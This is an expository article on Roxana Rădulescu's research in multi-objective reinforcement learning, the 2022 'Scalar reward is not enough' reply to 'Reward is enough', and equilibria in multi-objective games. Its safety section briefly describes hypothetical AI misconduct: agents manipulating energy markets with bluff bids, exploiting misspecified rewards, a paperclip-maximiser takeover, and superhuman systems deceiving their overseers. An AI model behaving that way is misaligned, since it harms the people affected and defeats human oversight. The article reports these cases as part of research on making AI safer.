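# Roxana Rădulescu on multi-objective decision making and why scalar reward is not enough

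## Rădulescu's career and the ideas her work builds on

Roxana Rădulescu is a computer scientist at Utrecht University who studies artificial agents that learn to pursue several goals at once, often among other agents with their own goals. Her work comes up in debates on AI safety because she and eleven others co-wrote "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), which disputes that maximising a single number could produce general intelligence and warns that building AI that way would be unsafe.

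### From Bucharest to Utrecht

According to her Vrije Universiteit Brussel profile, Rădulescu completed a BSc in computer science at the University Politehnica of Bucharest in 2013, then moved to Brussels for a master's degree with a specialisation in AI (2015) and a doctorate (September 2021). Her master's thesis, listed in the university's research portal, simulated a change in Dutch grammatical gender by having a population of agents play language games.

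Rădulescu continued to study groups of interacting agents. According to an early CV, she joined SMILE-IT, a project on stable multi-agent learning for networks, as a doctoral researcher. Her doctorate dealt with systems in which each agent has its own objectives. Rădulescu (2020) briefly summarized that research in *A Utility-Based Perspective on Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* and gave the longer-term aim as creating mixed groups of people and machines that can cope with members who rank the objectives differently.

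After her doctorate, she stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher, funded from 1 October 2022 by a fellowship from the Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO). Her FWO project was about teams in which all agents receive the same reward but may value it differently.

Her biographies suggest that she moved to Utrecht in 2024. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, still acknowledged FWO support for her in January of that year, and the biography for a 2024 talk, *How Risk Attitudes and Uncertainty Impact Cooperation in Public Good Games*, still described her as a fellow in Brussels. The organisers of MOMA, an event at that year's ECAI conference, introduced her as an assistant professor at Utrecht. Utrecht University lists her in its Intelligent Systems group. She has kept an affiliation in Brussels, and the organisers' list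 for MODeM's *Multi-Objective Decision Making Workshop at ECAI 2025*, which she helped run, names her universities in both cities.

### Rewards, policies and the Pareto front

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent, such as a program that drives a car, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts, training shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever collects the most total reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. A policy can involve chance, so it is formally defined as assigning a probability to every action in every situation.

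Usually the reward is a scalar, a single number. But a driver wants to arrive quickly and safely without burning too much fuel. Rădulescu used these three objectives as an example in the abstract of her keynote at ALA 2025, a workshop on learning agents. To train a self-driving car with a scalar reward, an engineer has to decide beforehand how many minutes a litre of petrol is worth and how many minutes avoiding a near miss is worth, then combine everything into one number. The alternative is a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective.

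On paper the change is small. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, start from the standard model of a decision problem. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In the multi-objective version only the reward function differs: it returns d numbers instead of one, with d at least 2. The result of a whole trip is then a vector as well,

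p = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward vector of one step and the addition goes objective by objective. The value of a policy is the average of p over many trips.

Suppose training produced four driving policies with the following average scores out of ten, where higher is always better. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 9 | 3 | 2 |
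| Steady | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Crawl | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Erratic | 4 | 6 | 5 |

If each policy had one score, the best policy would be the one with the highest. Three scores per policy are enough to rule out Erratic, because Steady beats it on every objective. But they don't determine which of Sprint, Steady and Crawl is best, because switching from any of them to another lowers at least one score. These three make up the Pareto front: the policies for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

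Choosing among them takes a utility function, u, a rule that turns a vector of results into one number for how much a user values it. The most common kind is linear utility, a weighted sum:

u(p) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. A user who weights the three objectives equally should take Steady, which scores 6.7, against 6.3 for Crawl and 4.7 for Sprint. Someone late for work might put 0.6 on speed and 0.2 on each of the other two objectives, and then Sprint scores highest, with 6.4 to Steady's 6.0.

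The multi-objective approach still leaves room for a single number, because a user who can choose between policies has some ranking of them, explicit or not. Hayes and colleagues object to an engineer fixing that ranking before training, when nobody has yet seen which trade-offs are available.

Not all preferences fit a weighted sum. In their survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) describe a user who needs a minimum on one objective and gets no utility below it. A passenger, for example, might find a trip worthless if its safety score is under 7, however high its speed score. In general, the survey assumes only that users want more of each objective.

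### Averaging before or after valuing

Once utility is not linear, it matters whether one first averages the results and then values them, or the other way round. The survey has a name for each order. Scalarised expected returns (SER) means averaging the result vectors first and applying the utility function to the average:

SER: u(E[p])

Here E stands for the average over many runs of the policy. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) means applying the utility function to each run's result and averaging afterwards:

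ESR: E[u(p)]

SER and ESR can assign different values to the same policy for the same user. Suppose a policy gets (4, 0) if a fair coin lands heads and (0, 4) if it lands tails, and the user values a result by the product of its two numbers, so a zero on either objective makes the result worth nothing. Under SER, the average result is (2, 2), and its product is 4. Under ESR, heads is worth 4 × 0 = 0 and tails is worth 0 × 4 = 0, so the average is 0.

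The right criterion depends on what the user cares about. Rădulescu and colleagues describe commuters who keep to a monthly travel budget and want to be on time at least 75% of the time. SER suits them because a bad day doesn't matter if the month goes well overall. Other commuters must be on time every day, so they need ESR. Hayes and colleagues also place medical treatment under ESR, because a patient lives with the outcome of one course of treatment and doesn't benefit from a good average across patients.

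Using the wrong criterion can reverse a decision. Suppose the example had a second policy, a compromise that gets (1.5, 1.5) every time, for a product of 2.25. The SER user would still prefer the coin, which scores 4, but the ESR user would prefer the compromise, because the coin scores 0 under ESR.

A weighted sum would also never select the compromise. Whatever the weights, the compromise scores 1.5, while the better of (4, 0) and (0, 4) scores at least 2. An engineer who searched for good policies by trying one set of weights after another would never find it. How much this matters depends on the criterion. Hayes and colleagues note that random mixtures of the policies that weighted sums do find are enough to construct a Pareto front. Such mixtures, including the coin flip, suit a user who cares about averages. They don't help the ESR user, and Hayes and colleagues expect that patients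 would object to a random choice of medicine.

With linear utility the disagreement between SER and ESR vanishes, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages:

E[w₁p₁ + w₂p₂] = w₁E[p₁] + w₂E[p₂]

With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, for instance, heads is worth 3 and tails is worth 1, so their average value is 2, which is also the value of the average result, (2, 2).

The coin example also shows that some preferences do not fit into a scalar reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the average of a single number. The average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so flipping a coin between two policies can never score higher than both. But for the SER user, always getting (4, 0) scores 0, always getting (0, 4) scores 0, and flipping a coin between them scores 4. No single numbers assigned to the two outcomes can reproduce this ranking.

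Scalar reward is easier to use under ESR, where the score is already the average of a number. A designer who knows u could in principle give u(p) as one reward at the end of each trip. Applying u to each step does not work. Leaving discounting aside, if the first leg of a trip earns (4, 0) and the second (0, 4), the whole trip earns (4, 4), worth 16, while the two legs valued separately are worth nothing. Standard algorithms rely on rewards that add up from step to step, which is why Hayes and colleagues call it mathematically impossible, within many reinforcement learning frameworks, to convert to a scalar in advance when utility is non-linear. Giving the reward at the end avoids this problem, but the agent then generally has to keep track of what it has collected so far, which gives it more situations to learn about.

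### The ALA workshop

Some of these ideas appeared at Adaptive and Learning Agents (ALA), a workshop that Rădulescu helped to run. It takes place every year alongside the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). It is meant to raise interest in agents that learn or adapt, encourage collaboration, and bring computer scientists together with people from fields such as game theory and biology who study similar topics. The workshop accepts work in progress and outlook papers as well as finished research, so ideas tend to appear there early.

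Rădulescu sat on the programme committee of ALA 2018, chaired a session and co-wrote a paper on using tolls to steer drivers' choice of route, but the call for papers lists four other people as organisers. The programme also included a talk by Diederik Roijers, Denis Steckelmacher and Ann Nowé on learning for "the expected utility of the return", another name for ESR.

She co-organised the ALA workshop from 2019 to 2021. She sent out the 2019 call, *Deadline Extended* (Radulescu, 2019), on behalf of herself, Patrick MacAlpine, Patrick Mannion and Bei Peng. AAMAS's *Accepted Workshops* lists her as a 2020 organiser with Felipe Leno da Silva, Fernando Santos and MacAlpine, and in 2021 she organised the workshop with Conor Hayes, Leno da Silva, Roijers and Santos. APPIA's *Call for Papers* for 2022 names Hayes, Francisco Cruz, Santos and Leno da Silva as organisers, and Rădulescu returned to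 the programme committee that year.

Her own research on games with several objectives appeared at ALA before it reached journals. She and four co-authors presented an early version of their paper on equilibria there in 2019. ALA 2020 included a follow-up, with Yijie Zhang as first author, on agents that try to model their opponents. That year Roijers also gave an invited talk on the reasons decision problems need several objectives, including an ethical one, and Peter Vamplew, later the first author of "Scalar reward is not enough", had a paper on a weakness of some multi-objective learning methods. In 2021 a long talk by Manel Rodríguez-Soto, Juan Antonio Rodriguez Aguilar and Maite Lopez-Sanchez covered using multi-objective reinforcement learning to guarantee that an agent learns ethical behaviour. None of the organisers wrote that paper, and including it did not mean they endorsed it,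 but researchers at ALA were already linking several objectives to safe behaviour before the 2022 reply.

The people overlap as much as the topics. Three of the five organisers of ALA 2021 (Hayes, Rădulescu and Roijers) co-wrote both the practical guide and the reply. Eight of the reply's first ten authors, as listed by researchportal.be, a register of Flemish research, also worked on the guide. Rădulescu wrote the 2019 survey with Mannion, Roijers and Nowé, all of whom worked on the guide too. Where the survey, the guide and the reply agree, the agreement therefore comes largely from the same people.

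## The 2022 reply to "Reward is enough"

Rădulescu and her co-authors were replying to *Reward is enough*, in which four prominent reinforcement learning researchers (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, perception, memory and social skill don't need to be trained separately, because an agent that pursues one simple goal in a complicated enough world will need them all. A squirrel that only wants to be less hungry has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff about the hiding place. The paper's main example from AI is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing, and discovered new opening sequences as it learned.

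"Reward is enough" argues that almost any reward could lead an agent to develop general intelligence. For example, an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might, in order to collect more, learn to classify pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles.

Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar and write that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They count multi-objective learning among the specialised problems whose solutions do not usually generalise. In a footnote, they distinguish their proposal from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which says that a scalar reward can represent every goal. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing one such goal. An agent could be highly intelligent even if its reward failed to express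 what its users wanted, so an argument against one hypothesis may not refute the other.

The reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), has twelve authors, with Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia first and Rădulescu fifth. They accept that agents maximise reward but deny that a scalar reward is enough, and they add that even if it were, building general AI that way would be too dangerous. Three of them, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, also made the safety case to a wider audience in January 2022 in an Alignment Forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

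Other critics went further. Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). A commenter under the forum post complained that the same arguments would also support a "physics-is-enough" hypothesis.

### Trade-offs that weighted sums miss

Vamplew and colleagues start their technical case with weighted combinations, pointing out that some policies on the Pareto front are not the best under any set of weights. For example, three policies might reliably earn (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), for a user who again values a result by the product of its two numbers. The table adds a fourth option, flipping a coin before each run to choose between the first and third policies.

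| Policy | Average result | Equally weighted sum | Product, SER | Product, ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First extreme | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | (4, 4) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Second extreme | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | (5, 5) | 5 | 25 | 0 |

For any choice of weights, one of the extremes beats the compromise by at least 5 to 4, but this user values the compromise at 16 and each extreme at 0.

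Under SER, the coin flip is worth 25, so a user who cares about averages doesn't want the compromise. The argument therefore holds only if the agent can't randomise or the user cares about each individual run (ESR).

Even for the ESR user, a designer can give the product as a single reward at the end of each run, and an ordinary agent would then choose the compromise. The example therefore rules out weighted sums but not scalar reward.

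Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that an agent can optimise ESR this way, but they point out drawbacks. The agent learns slowly because it gets no feedback until the end of the run. It also generally has to track its reward on each objective, so they ask why it shouldn't learn from those rewards directly. They concede that slow learning doesn't contradict the hypothesis, since Silver and colleagues make no promise about how fast an agent will learn.

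Under SER, a scalar reward does fail, because no choice of rewards for the two extremes can make a coin flip between them score higher than both. The designer can at best make all three tie, which gives the agent no reason to prefer the flip to an extreme that the user finds worthless. The only fix is to redefine a run, for example by counting a month of trips as one. The designer can then set the reward to the product of the month's averages, but the agent gets feedback only once a month.

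### Which preferences fit into one number

Vamplew and colleagues also cite lexicographic preferences, which rank objectives in strict order of priority. A passenger who ranks safety above speed in this way always takes the safer trip and considers speed only when two trips are equally safe.

If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the scalar 11 × safety + speed still works, because one point of safety outweighs any difference in speed. But averages can fall between whole numbers. An average safety of 5.05 with a speed of 0 should beat a safety of 5 with a speed of 10, but the formula gives the first 55.55 and the second 65. A larger multiplier fails in the same way when the gap in safety is small enough. No other formula works either, because it would have to give each level of safety its own stretch of the number line to hold all the speeds, and there are more levels than separate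 stretches.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a scalar reward can express a set of preferences. They considered rewards that depend only on the agent's latest experience, and proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: the user can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal.
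- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which one is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

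The lexicographic passenger violates continuity, because no gain in speed makes up for even a tiny loss of average safety. The SER user violates independence. To that user, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both worth 0, so independence implies that swapping one for the other in half of the runs should change nothing, but it raises the value to 25. Bowling and colleagues give a related example, in which a designer maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. An option that breaks the limit ranks below one that respects it. If each is mixed with a third option that is well above the limit, so that both mixtures respect it, the ranking can flip.

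Whether scalar reward can express every goal therefore depends on whether goals that violate these conditions are legitimate. Bowling and colleagues treat the conditions as requirements of rationality. This standard is demanding, because someone who keeps to a monthly travel budget violates independence when each trip counts as a separate run, and keeping to a budget is not obviously irrational.

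Skalse and Abate (2024) gave a sharper result for several objectives in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. If a scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies in the same order as a multi-objective criterion based on average results, that criterion must amount to a weighted sum of the objectives. This excludes lexicographic preferences and, except in degenerate cases, judging a policy by its worst objective or by how many thresholds it reaches.

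They also found that a weaker requirement is easy to meet. For any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some scalar reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Silver and colleagues already grant that a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour.

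Precup and Singh, two of the four researchers who wrote "Reward is enough", also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which showed that some tasks cannot be expressed with a reward of this kind. In one example, an agent must take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states.

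These results are evidence against Sutton's claim that a scalar can represent every goal, unless "goal" is defined more narrowly. They don't show that an agent with a scalar reward would lack intelligence.

### When fuel prices rise

Another argument in the reply is that an agent with a vector reward can adapt faster when priorities change. An engineer might train a self-driving car on a scalar reward that balances travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel then becomes much more expensive, the engineer has to rewrite the reward and the car has to relearn its policy. A car with a vector reward could have learned policies for many weightings in advance, so it could switch as soon as its operator put more weight on fuel.

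The group's later paper *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), which Rădulescu co-wrote, describes how an agent can learn many policies without training from scratch for each. One neural network takes the utility function's settings as an extra input, and experience gathered under one setting also improves the policies for the others.

This advantage holds even when preferences are weighted sums, but only if the designer didn't foresee the change. If the car could observe the price of fuel and its scalar reward counted money spent, it could also learn to adapt by training across a range of prices. A change in what people value is harder to handle this way, because the car rarely has a signal like a fuel price to observe.

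The reply also rejects the charge of specialisation, arguing that scalar methods are the more specialised ones. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, while converting a vector to a scalar loses information. Sutton sees it differently. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, he responded to a 2015 presentation of theirs by saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". In the 2024 paper, Vamplew and colleagues restate their point formally, treating standard reinforcement learning as the case with one objective and a utility function that leaves its value unchanged. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't settle which formulation is more useful for building intelligent agents.

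The more general formulation also has a drawback that its supporters noticed only recently. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) imagine an agent that receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, then chooses one of the two as its second reward. The user scores a run by the lower of its two totals. If the agent knows its first reward, it picks the other one and always scores 4. If it doesn't, it guesses wrong half the time and averages 2.

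Agents with non-linear utility therefore generally need to keep receiving rewards after training ends, unlike conventional agents with a fixed policy. This is not a problem in a video game, but a robot may have trained with thermal cameras and motion sensors that its owner's home lacks. Vamplew and Foale suggest training the agent with a learned model that estimates the rewards. In their example, the estimate is always the average, (2, 2), so it doesn't help with the guess. But an agent that trained with the model could learn to take a safer route worth 3.

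### Concessions and the argument from biology

Vamplew and colleagues agree that scalar reward is enough for knowledge and learning and for imitation, two of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. They also accept that it can lead agents to develop and use a language, but dispute that it can account for the full complexity of human language, because a speaker may want to persuade someone and also keep that person's trust. However, an agent that maximises one long-run reward would also have a reason to protect trust if losing it reduces its later reward. On social intelligence, they cite Rădulescu's finding that games with several objectives may have no Nash equilibrium. Much of this part of the reply concerns what is more natural or more likely with several objectives, which is a weaker claim than the title's claim that scalar reward is not enough.

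The biological argument is that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, but the animals it produces have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst, pain avoidance and social contact. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, and the authors conclude that one signal couldn't combine them. They also argue that the brain has no single reward. Dopamine mostly signals the difference between expected and actual reward, across many kinds of learning. One brain region may convert different rewards into a common currency, but the exchange rate shifts with context, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence that animals have several drives, but weaker evidence against a scalar reward, which can also depend on how hungry the animal is.

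Evolution is also an awkward example for the reply, because a process with one objective produced all of these drives. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial agent with a scalar reward might likewise develop internal objectives. They think building the objectives in is more practical, but they concede that practical difficulty doesn't refute a theoretical hypothesis.

### The safety argument

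Vamplew, Smith and colleagues hardened their position on safety between the 2021 preprint of *Scalar reward is not enough* and the journal version. In the preprint, they called scalar reward "undesirable" for developing general AI, while in the journal version they called it "insufficient" for general AI aligned with human interests.

Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector as encouraging, because such a simple reward could lead to so much ability. Vamplew and colleagues compare it with the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. In their less dramatic example, software agents that trade locally generated green energy for households might learn to submit bluff bids or manipulate the market to keep bills low.

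The forum post recommends adding objectives for safety, law and social norms. That would help, but an agent with a vector reward still maximises one number, its user's utility, and can do so as single-mindedly as an agent with a scalar reward. If the objectives omit something people care about, the agent has as much reason to sacrifice it as the pebble collector does.

One remedy is to limit how much the agent wants, and this doesn't take several objectives. In their 2024 paper, Vamplew and colleagues propose a utility function for a single reward:

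u = −|ω − total reward|

Utility rises until the agent has collected ω, a satisfactory amount, and falls if it collects more. The authors acknowledge that a designer could get the same effect by changing the scalar reward. But with a separate utility function, they argue, the agent can learn policies for many values of ω, and people can compare the policies before choosing one.

Misspecified reward is a more ordinary danger. Designers often write rewards that an agent can satisfy in unintended ways, and Vamplew and colleagues expect fewer such mistakes if designers specify each objective separately. In the forum post, they cite their own research on side effects, where finding a safe policy for some problems took much more tuning with single-objective agents. This is modest support for a claim about general AI. A commenter asked about the benefit of splitting a reward into several channels.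 The authors answered that it is hard to write a single number that covers everything that matters, that the agent may never learn the best trade-off from it, and that the agent learns nothing about values outside its current reward.

Their argument from ethical disagreement is stronger, because it holds even if agents with vector rewards are just as single-minded as those with scalar rewards. Philosophers disagree about ethics, moral values differ between cultures and political parties, and priorities change, so no one should expect engineers to get the trade-offs right the first time. Most engineers also aren't ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for how others use the system. If the objectives stay separate, the people who are responsible can see the trade-offs and change them.

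Keeping objectives separate could also help a system recognise when to ask for help. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, product damage and output. If it can estimate its uncertainty about the right trade-off, it can defer to a person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for later review.

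Vector rewards should also allow agents to give better explanations. A vector agent could report that turning left would take a few seconds longer but halve the risk of hitting someone, while a scalar agent can report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward.

### The review-and-adjust cycle

The reply combines these ideas in a procedure for developing and supervising AI systems:

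1. The system learns a set of policies that together cover all possible utility functions.
2. An overseer selects one policy from the set, possibly with feedback from users.
3. The system carries out that policy.
4. The overseer reviews the outcome together with the system's explanation, either after an incident or as part of a regular inspection.
5. The overseer adjusts whatever went wrong. Sometimes choosing another policy from the set is enough, and the system needs no retraining. At other times, people have to add an objective, and the system has to learn again.

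The first step requires a lot of computation. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley note that multi-objective learning generally takes more than scalar learning, and that the gap widens with each added objective. The fourth step depends on how good the overseer is, and in their scheme the overseer may be a human, another AI or the system itself. A system reviewing its own conduct is a much weaker check than a person.

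The authors admit that oversight may fail altogether, because a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for people to follow. They argue that trying to oversee it is still better than not trying, and that giving it several objectives would make it more transparent. But they do not guarantee that vector reward would be enough for anyone to manage such a system.

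### What Silver and Sutton have said since

Silver and Sutton have since moved towards rewards with many components. Their *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) predicts agents that become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), these agents could build their rewards from many measurements, such as costs, error rates and health data, and revise them after feedback. A health assistant, for instance, could combine a user's goal of getting fit with their vital signs. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Silver and Sutton also expect safety benefits, because agents could learn to recognise unintended consequences and people could refine the rewards.

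This answers part of the reply, because a reward that changes with feedback is no longer a fixed weighting, and the feedback partly replaces the review-and-adjust cycle. But the agent still combines its signals into one reward, and someone has to decide how. A blogger objects in *Experience Is More Than Reward* that Silver and Sutton don't explain which signal should take priority when two conflict.

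Vamplew and colleagues worried in 2022 partly because Silver and his co-authors were influential and worked at DeepMind, which had the means to act on their ideas. Silver now has his own company. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, that it is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

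## Games with several objectives and no stable outcome

In *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) proved that games with several objectives may have no Nash equilibrium, using a game small enough to check by hand. Vamplew and colleagues take this as a sign that vector rewards make problems with several agents "fundamentally different".

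In a normal-form game, each player picks one action without seeing what the others pick, and a table lists everyone's payoff for every combination of actions. A player can pick the same action every time (a pure strategy) or choose at random with set probabilities (a mixed strategy). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick each option a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

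In a multi-objective normal-form game, each payoff is a vector, and each player applies a utility function either to the average vector (SER) or to the vector from each play (ESR).

### The (Im)balancing act

In the game that Rădulescu and her co-authors call the (Im)balancing act, two players each choose left (L), middle (M) or right (R). One player's choice determines the row of the payoff table, the other's determines the column, and both receive the vector in that cell.

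| | Column player: L | Column player: M | Column player: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: L** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Row player: M** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Row player: R** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

They value the vectors differently:

row player: u₁ = p₁² + p₂²

column player: u₂ = p₁ × p₂

The row player prefers lopsided results and the column player prefers balanced ones. A result of (4, 0) is worth 16 to the row player and 0 to the column player, while (2, 2) is worth 8 and 4.

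Under ESR, the players value each cell before averaging, so two ordinary payoffs can stand in for each vector (the row player's comes first):

| | Column player: L | Column player: M | Column player: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: L** | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| **Row player: M** | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Row player: R** | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

Each payoff is now a single number, so Nash's theorem applies. The same conversion works for any finite game and any utility functions, which is how Rădulescu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists under ESR. In one equilibrium of this game, the column player always plays M and the row player plays L or R with equal probability. Neither gains by switching, since the row player gets 10 and would get 8 from M, while the column player gets 3 and would average 2 from L or R.

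Under SER, this equilibrium no longer holds. The row player's even mix of (3, 1) and (1, 3) averages to (2, 2), worth 8, whereas always playing L gives (3, 1), worth 10. But the column player then does better by switching to R, which brings the result back to (2, 2). The row player responds with R, which gives (0, 4). The column player moves to L, and the row player follows, which gives (4, 0). The column player then returns to R, and the cycle repeats.

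No pair of strategies is stable. Count L as 0, M as 1 and R as 2, and let k be the sum of the two players' choices. Every cell in the first table is then (4 − k, k), and under SER only the average of k matters. The column player wants that average to be 2, and the row player wants it as far from 2 as possible. Whatever the other does, the column player can bring the average to exactly 2, and the row player can move it at least 1 away by playing only L or only R. So at least one of them always has a reason to switch.

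The players' interests are just as opposed under ESR, where an equilibrium exists. Under SER, however, being unpredictable can leave a player worse off. In an ordinary game, a player who mixes two equally good actions does as well as with either one alone. Here, when the column player plays M, the row player gets 10 from L and 10 from R but only 8 from mixing them evenly. The row player therefore has to commit to one action, which the column player can then exploit.

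With linear utility, SER and ESR agree, so an equilibrium always exists under SER too. An equilibrium can fail to exist only under SER with a non-linear utility function.

### Restoring stability with a signal

Players can sometimes coordinate through an outside device that recommends an action to each of them. If no player gains by disobeying while the others obey, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. In Rădulescu and her co-authors' version, each driver's average payoff is 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium, but it can be 5¼ if the device never recommends that both drive on.

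Under SER, the effect of a signal depends on what each player averages over. In what Rădulescu and colleagues call the single-signal case, a player values the average result separately for each recommendation. Their example is a smart grid in which the electricity price is the signal. The price stays the same for an hour or more, while appliances decide every ten minutes whether to run. In the multi-signal case, the recommendation can change with every play, and a player values the average result across all recommendations.

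The device proposed for the (Im)balancing act always recommends M to the column player, and it recommends L to the row player 75% of the time and R 25% of the time. In the single-signal case, the row player gets 10 by following either recommendation and can't do better. The column player's average payoff is (2.5, 1.5), which gives a utility of 3.75. Switching to R would give the same utility, and switching to L would lower it to 1.75.

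This meets their definition, which considers only switches to another single action. A column player who played M half the time and R the other half would average (2, 2), worth 4, and so would gain by disobeying. The theorem still holds, because recommending L and R equally often removes that gain by giving the column player (2, 2) for obeying.

In the multi-signal case, the row player averages payoffs over both recommendations. Following them gives an average payoff of (2.5, 1.5), which is worth 8.5 to the player, but always playing L is worth 10. No other signal produces a stable outcome in this game either, because one of the players can always gain by changing the average payoff.

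Rădulescu and her co-authors also tested this with learning agents. They ran 100 repetitions of 10,000 episodes, with one play per episode. Each agent estimated the average vector for each of its actions, calculated the mixed strategy with the highest utility, and sometimes acted at random to explore. When there was a signal, the agents followed it for the first 500 episodes and then chose freely.

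Without a signal, the agents never settled and mostly cycled among (L, R), (R, L) and (M, M), all of which give (2, 2), the column player's favourite result. In the single-signal case, they explored and then returned to the recommended actions. The column agent ended up always playing M, so it didn't find the profitable mixture. In the multi-signal case, the agents drifted away from the recommendations. The column agent gradually replaced M with R, and the row agent tried to follow it to R, with limited success.

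A third game, with different payoffs but the same utility functions, had outcomes that the authors identified as equilibria. Without a signal, the agents reached one of these equilibria about 95% of the time. A signal that switched at random between the two better equilibria raised average utility from 13.98 to 14.99 for the row agent and from 4.38 to 5 for the column agent.

### Preferences that guarantee an equilibrium

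Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, a paper that Rădulescu co-wrote, found a condition that rules out the endless chase. An equilibrium always exists under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Continuous means that utility has no sudden jumps. Quasiconcave means that a mixture of two results is never worth less than the worse of the two:

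u(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ min{u(x), u(y)}, for any λ from 0 to 1

The column player's product meets this condition when payoffs are not negative. The row player's sum of squares doesn't, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 16 while their average, (2, 2), is worth 8. Economists often assume quasiconcave utility, since it describes people who prefer balance to extremes. The (Im)balancing act therefore depends on a player with fairly unusual tastes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so other preferences may still allow an equilibrium. The condition doesn't cover a passenger who finds any trip below a safety threshold worthless, because their utility jumps at the threshold.

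A stable outcome is not guaranteed when players prefer extremes, even if they all share that preference. In a second counterexample, two players each have two actions and use the sum of squares as their utility function. One player gains when their choices match and the other when they differ. In an ordinary game of this kind, both would choose at random. Here, randomizing lowers a player's own utility, so neither player does it, and no pair of fixed choices is stable.

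Players can also differ in whether they average utilities (ESR) or payoffs (SER). Röpke and colleagues imagine a small gym where an occasional visitor cares about each workout (ESR) and an athlete cares about the balance of a long training schedule (SER). The visitor always runs. For the athlete, running gives 4 for cardiovascular health and 1 for strength, while lifting gives 1 and 4. The athlete's utility is the product of the two averages, so an even mix gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, compared with 4 for always doing either. These strategies form an equilibrium, which shows that SER can describe an everyday preference without causing instability.

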